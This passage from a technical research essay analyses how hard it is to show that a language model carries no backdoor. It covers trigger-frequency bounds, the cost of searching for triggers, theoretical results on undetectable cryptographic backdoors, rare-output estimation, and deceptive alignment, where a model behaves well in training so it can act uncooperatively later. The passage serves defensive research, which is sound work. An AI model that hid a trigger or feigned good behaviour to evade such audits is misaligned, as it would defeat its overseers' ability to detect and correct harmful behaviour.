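N · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/N. A larger f would have produced at least one triggered input more than 95% of the time, so after N draws without one, f is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

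The investigator needs about 3 million draws to lower the bound to one in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a frequency of one in a million, the behaviour would still occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one expected occurrence in a billion uses would take 3 billion draws.

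The rule also assumes that the investigator would recognise every triggered input. If they would recognise only 60%, the bound rises to 3/(0.6N), or 5/N. Scoring each input by its loss correlations might help detect triggered inputs whose outputs look normal. But Lyons Keenan and colleagues needed 12 seconds per input for Gemma, and at that rate 3 million inputs would take about 14 months on one processor.

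*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, separates the same two difficulties. It tests a new model on conversation contexts from real use, which leaves the problems of simulating enough conversations and auditing them sensitively enough to notice misbehaviour. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the paper's method cannot reliably identify behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still appear almost 5,000 times in a billion messages.

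The bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Three million clean results on prompts from 2026 would be good evidence about the model's behavior on prompts from that year, but almost no evidence about what it will do in 2032.

### Absent from a stated list

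A claim about a list of triggers doesn't depend on how often they occur in ordinary use, but the list can be very long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible single-token triggers and 50,000², or 2.5 billion, ordered pairs.

One LLC estimate can test several candidates together. If 100 candidates supply equal parts of the probe data and one of them is the real trigger, the trigger share is 0.01. With a half-signal share of 0.01, as in the earlier example, each trigger-only weight then still contributes half its full value. At one minute per estimate on one machine, the search would take this long:

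| Candidates | Number | Pools of 100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 50,000 | 500 | 8 hours |
| Ordered pairs | 2.5 billion | 25 million | 48 years |
| Ordered triples | 125 trillion | 1.25 trillion | 2.4 million years |

A thousand machines could finish the pairs in about 17 days, but the triples would still take 2,400 years. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B has nine tokens, and there are about 2 × 10⁴² sequences of that length.

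These figures rest on generous assumptions. The estimates are assumed to have no noise, so half the signal is always enough to identify a pool that contains the trigger. The trigger is also assumed to work in any prompt, whereas some real backdoors need a suitable context too. The settings allow a half-signal share of 0.01, much lower than at some published settings.

With noise, even a test that wrongly flags only one clean pool in 1,000 would flag 25,000 of the 25 million. The investigator would have to repeat estimates and average them, which affects the best pool size. In a pool of K candidates, the trigger share is 1/K and a trigger-only weight contributes

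½ / (1 + K·p*),

where p* is the half-signal share. If the noise has the same size for every pool, reaching a given signal-to-noise ratio takes a number of repeats proportional to (1 + K·p*)². The number of pools is proportional to 1/K, so the total number of runs is proportional to (1 + K·p*)²/K, which is smallest at K = 1/p*. Pools of 100 are therefore the best choice here, and pools of 10 or 1,000 would both take about three times as many runs.

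Reading the outputs would be quicker if a bad output is easy to recognise. At 100 short answers a second, one machine could try all 2.5 billion pairs in about 290 days. If the trigger works anywhere in any prompt, a prompt of 1,000 tokens can test 999 neighbouring pairs, and about 2.5 million such prompts could cover every pair. Pooling 100 of these prompts per LLC estimate would cut the 48 years to 17 days. But a backdoor might not fire when its trigger is surrounded by a thousand random tokens, so a negative result from this shortcut would be weaker evidence.

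### Absent everywhere

To claim that no trigger exists, an investigator needs a test that does not depend on trying triggers. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* discusses a theoretical obstacle to such tests from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In that paper's construction, the attacker uses a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor during training. Anyone with the secret key can then change the model's answer by slightly altering any input. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored model from an ordinary one, even with full access to the weights.

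An LLC estimate with a practical number of steps is an efficient procedure, so the theorem implies that estimates on data the investigator can generate without the key cannot reliably differ between the two models, whatever settings or components the investigator chooses. This rules out a general proof that a low LLC on trigger-free data means no backdoor. It does not show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable, because the result concerns a specially constructed model and relies on cryptographic assumptions.

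The obstacle is weaker when the defender only has to judge an input that has already arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function, which answers 0 or 1, from a given class of functions.
2. Chance selects one input from the distribution as the trigger.
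3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must answer differently on the trigger, but it may differ from the original on no more than a share ε of the distribution.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the function completely and run it on further random inputs. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, leaving the defender to guess. The defender wins by judging single inputs correctly and never has to find a trigger, so winning doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors.

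The defender's best possible performance depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. When the VC dimension is large, a function's answers on many inputs may reveal little about its answer on another. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's smallest possible chance of failure is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, up to the 50% that comes from guessing. The defender therefore almost always wins when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

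Rarity helps the defender in this game, although it weakens a pooled LLC estimate. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's own answers, then takes a majority vote among them on the input being checked. A rare backdoor is missing from most of the samples, so the new functions tend to give the original answer. The defender flags the input if the suspect function disagrees with the vote.

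For example, suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the two functions differ, and with enough votes the defender fails at most about 1.5% of the time. The Alignment Research Center says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With a VC dimension of a billion, the same guarantee would require ε to be one in a trillion. The center adds that networks often learn better in practice than such bounds suggest.

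Another strategy in the paper closely resembles sampling from a local posterior. The defender draws a function h with probability proportional to

P(h) · exp(−m·|h − g|),

where g is the function under test, |h − g| is the share of inputs on which the two disagree, and P is a prior distribution over the class. The defender flags the input if h and g give different answers on it. The number m acts like nβ in the LLC estimator, and |h − g| acts like a loss with the model's own outputs as targets. If m is too large, h copies the backdoor along with everything else, and if m is too small, h forgets the ordinary behaviour. With a good prior, this strategy does almost as well as voting.

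The resemblance gives some theoretical support to scoring each input by how its loss varies during sampling. But the theorem doesn't cover SGLD, which stays near the trained weights. The paper's strategy draws from the whole class, so it can reach functions that behave normally but have very different weights.

These strategies may take exponentially long. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it to win efficiently, but Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can win for some classes. Assuming that certain cryptographic tools exist, an attacker can take a program that produces random-looking answers from a secret key, change its answer only on the trigger, and scramble the program to hide the change. An efficient defender then does hardly better than guessing, even when given the trigger. The result applies to polynomial-size Boolean circuits,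 which are about as expressive as neural networks.

A function's structure can also make the defender's task easier than learning the function. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many questions the tree asks before it answers. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one random input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep, so an input that reaches one is suspicious. This check uses how the tree computes its answer and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar checks on other functions, but they also give an example where the obvious check fails, using two logical formulas that differ on one input. Every gate in the backdoored formula receives every pattern of inputs fairly often on ordinary data, so no gate looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

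### Assumptions that would shorten the search

If inputs containing only part of a trigger also scored higher, the investigator could find the trigger one token at a time. For a two-token trigger, they would try all 50,000 tokens to find one, then try all 50,000 again to find the other. This would take 1,000 pools, or 17 hours, instead of 25 million pools, or 48 years. A nine-token phrase would take 4,500 pools, or about three days, provided each additional correct token raised the score.

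The evidence for such a gradual response is mixed. One of the planted backdoors described earlier sometimes responded to part of its trigger phrase, while another responded more narrowly than expected. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that ordinary rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The harmful answers did not come from planted backdoors, but the result makes it risky to assume that similar prompts have similar scores. The defence in the undetectable-backdoor paper, which averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input, also needs a smoothness assumption.

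Limiting the possible meanings of the trigger helps too. If the trigger is one of 10,000 topics, the investigator needs 100 pools and the search takes less than two hours. If it is a combination of two topics, such as fruit and snow sports in one of the toy models described earlier, there are about 50 million possibilities and the search takes almost a year. The investigator can't easily check that the list contains the right topic. A topic can also be too broad, since a pool of prompts about travel might contain none about fishing trips.

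Knowing the training data would help most with long planted phrases. Suppose a model's fine-tuning data contain 10 million tokens and a phrase has to appear at least 100 times to become a working trigger. A phrase of a given length can start at no more than 10 million positions, so at most 100,000 different phrases of that length can appear 100 times. The investigator therefore needs no more than 1,000 pools, whether the phrase has two tokens or nine. For 260 billion tokens of pretraining data, roughly the amount used to train the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the limit rises to 2.6 billion phrases of each length. The calculation also assumes that the trigger appears word for word, so it doesn't cover triggers defined by meaning.

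### Estimating and forecasting rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating a rare behaviour's probability without drawing enough random inputs to see it. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight distributions of random prompts, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. For each distribution, they chose output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

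Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that makes the rare output more likely, and counts each success for less to compensate. If a successful prompt is 10,000 times more likely under the new distribution, it counts as 1/10,000 of a success. Another approach extrapolates from the model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton's best version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat plain random sampling.

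Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the behaviour, so it has the same difficulty as a search for triggers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no such inputs for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative applies a rising series of thresholds to activations. If one in ten of the remaining activations passes each of six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. But they sample activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones. If a backdoor has its own direction in activation space, that distribution would contain little information about what happens when the trigger appears.

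To detect a model that behaves well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. A small enough estimate of the probability of catastrophe would then come close to a claim that it never happens. However, under uniformly random tokens, a particular nine-token phrase has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴³ at any given position, and the experiments covered probabilities only down to 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton also note that avoiding false positives would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could not meet it by accident.

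Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour in much larger models. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response shows the behaviour. They take the ten highest values in the evaluation set, fit a line to them on a transformed scale, and extend it to larger numbers of queries. For example, suppose the top one in 100 queries has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001 and the top one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The negative natural logarithm of this probability has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by a quarter with every further factor of ten, the top one in 100,000 has a probability of about 0.02.

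When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for behaviour that becomes gradually more likely across queries, but less so for a backdoor with a sharp trigger. If none of the 900 queries contains the trigger, the ten highest values may all come from unrelated weaknesses, and the fitted line would then describe those weaknesses rather than the backdoor. Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when the distributions differ.

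Most newer methods also rely on some sign of progress toward the rare event. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use internal signals to devote more samples to partial texts that seem likely to lead to the event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used only a model's responses to estimate the probability of extremely long answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use. The method works well for length because a fairly long answer can guide the search toward a longer one. There is no such guidance for a backdoor that produces perfectly normal answers until the exact trigger appears.

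No published study appears to have combined these methods with LLCs. An obvious attempt would replace severity with an input's per-sample LLC, keep the highest-scoring inputs, alter them, and repeat. This might find a trigger if inputs close to the trigger also score highly, but each step would require many compute-intensive scores. Extrapolating the upper tail of clean inputs' scores could also help set a threshold for larger samples by predicting the highest score expected from clean inputs.

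Neither use would turn an LLC into a probability of bad behaviour, because that probability also depends on which inputs people send. The LLC describes a network's weights, so a backdoored network has the same LLC on a fixed probe set whether users send the trigger every day or never.

### Dispositions with no list of triggers

When nobody planted the disposition, the investigator has no poisoned phrase to recover and no attacker whose choices narrow the candidate triggers. They can still bound how often the behaviour occurs in a stated distribution, because random sampling doesn't require a list of candidates. But unplanted behaviour may not appear every time its trigger does. The model fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes gave a harmful answer to the fishing-trip question only 8.7% of the time. If N questions were sampled once each and none got a harmful answer, the bound on how often such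 questions occur would be 3/(0.087N), or about 34/N. Showing that they make up less than one in a million would therefore take about 34 million questions, rather than the 3 million needed if the trigger always worked.

A list of likely topics is also less useful, because someone who had read that model's fine-tuning data would probably have tested recipes rather than maritime business. Finding nothing on the obvious topics would support only a narrow claim.

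Deceptive alignment is a harder case. The Alignment Research Center uses the term for an AI system that deliberately behaves well in training so that it can behave uncooperatively later. The trigger would be evidence that training is over, which might be almost absent from a test set yet present in most real conversations. A bound that is correct for the test set could then be far too low for deployment. OpenAI's use of real conversation contexts removes many of the cues that distinguish tests from deployment, but those contexts would still lack cues that have yet to occur, such as a future date.

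The learnability results also transfer poorly. The Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model would differ from a cooperative one on very few training inputs, since training would otherwise correct it. ε would then be small, which should favour the defender. But the defender's guarantee relies on the trigger being chosen at random, whereas here it would depend on the model's own reasoning. Training new models on the suspect model's answers might recreate the conditions that produced the deception, and all the models could then give the same bad answer. Sampling functions near the suspect model could also fail if most of them share the disposition.

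Unlike the defender in the game, a developer can observe the whole training process. In the cryptographic construction, a defender with the secret key could easily detect the trigger, and the Alignment Research Center suggests that training records might play a similar role. With those records, a developer could compare restricted LLCs across checkpoints, as described earlier, but would still need suitable probe data.
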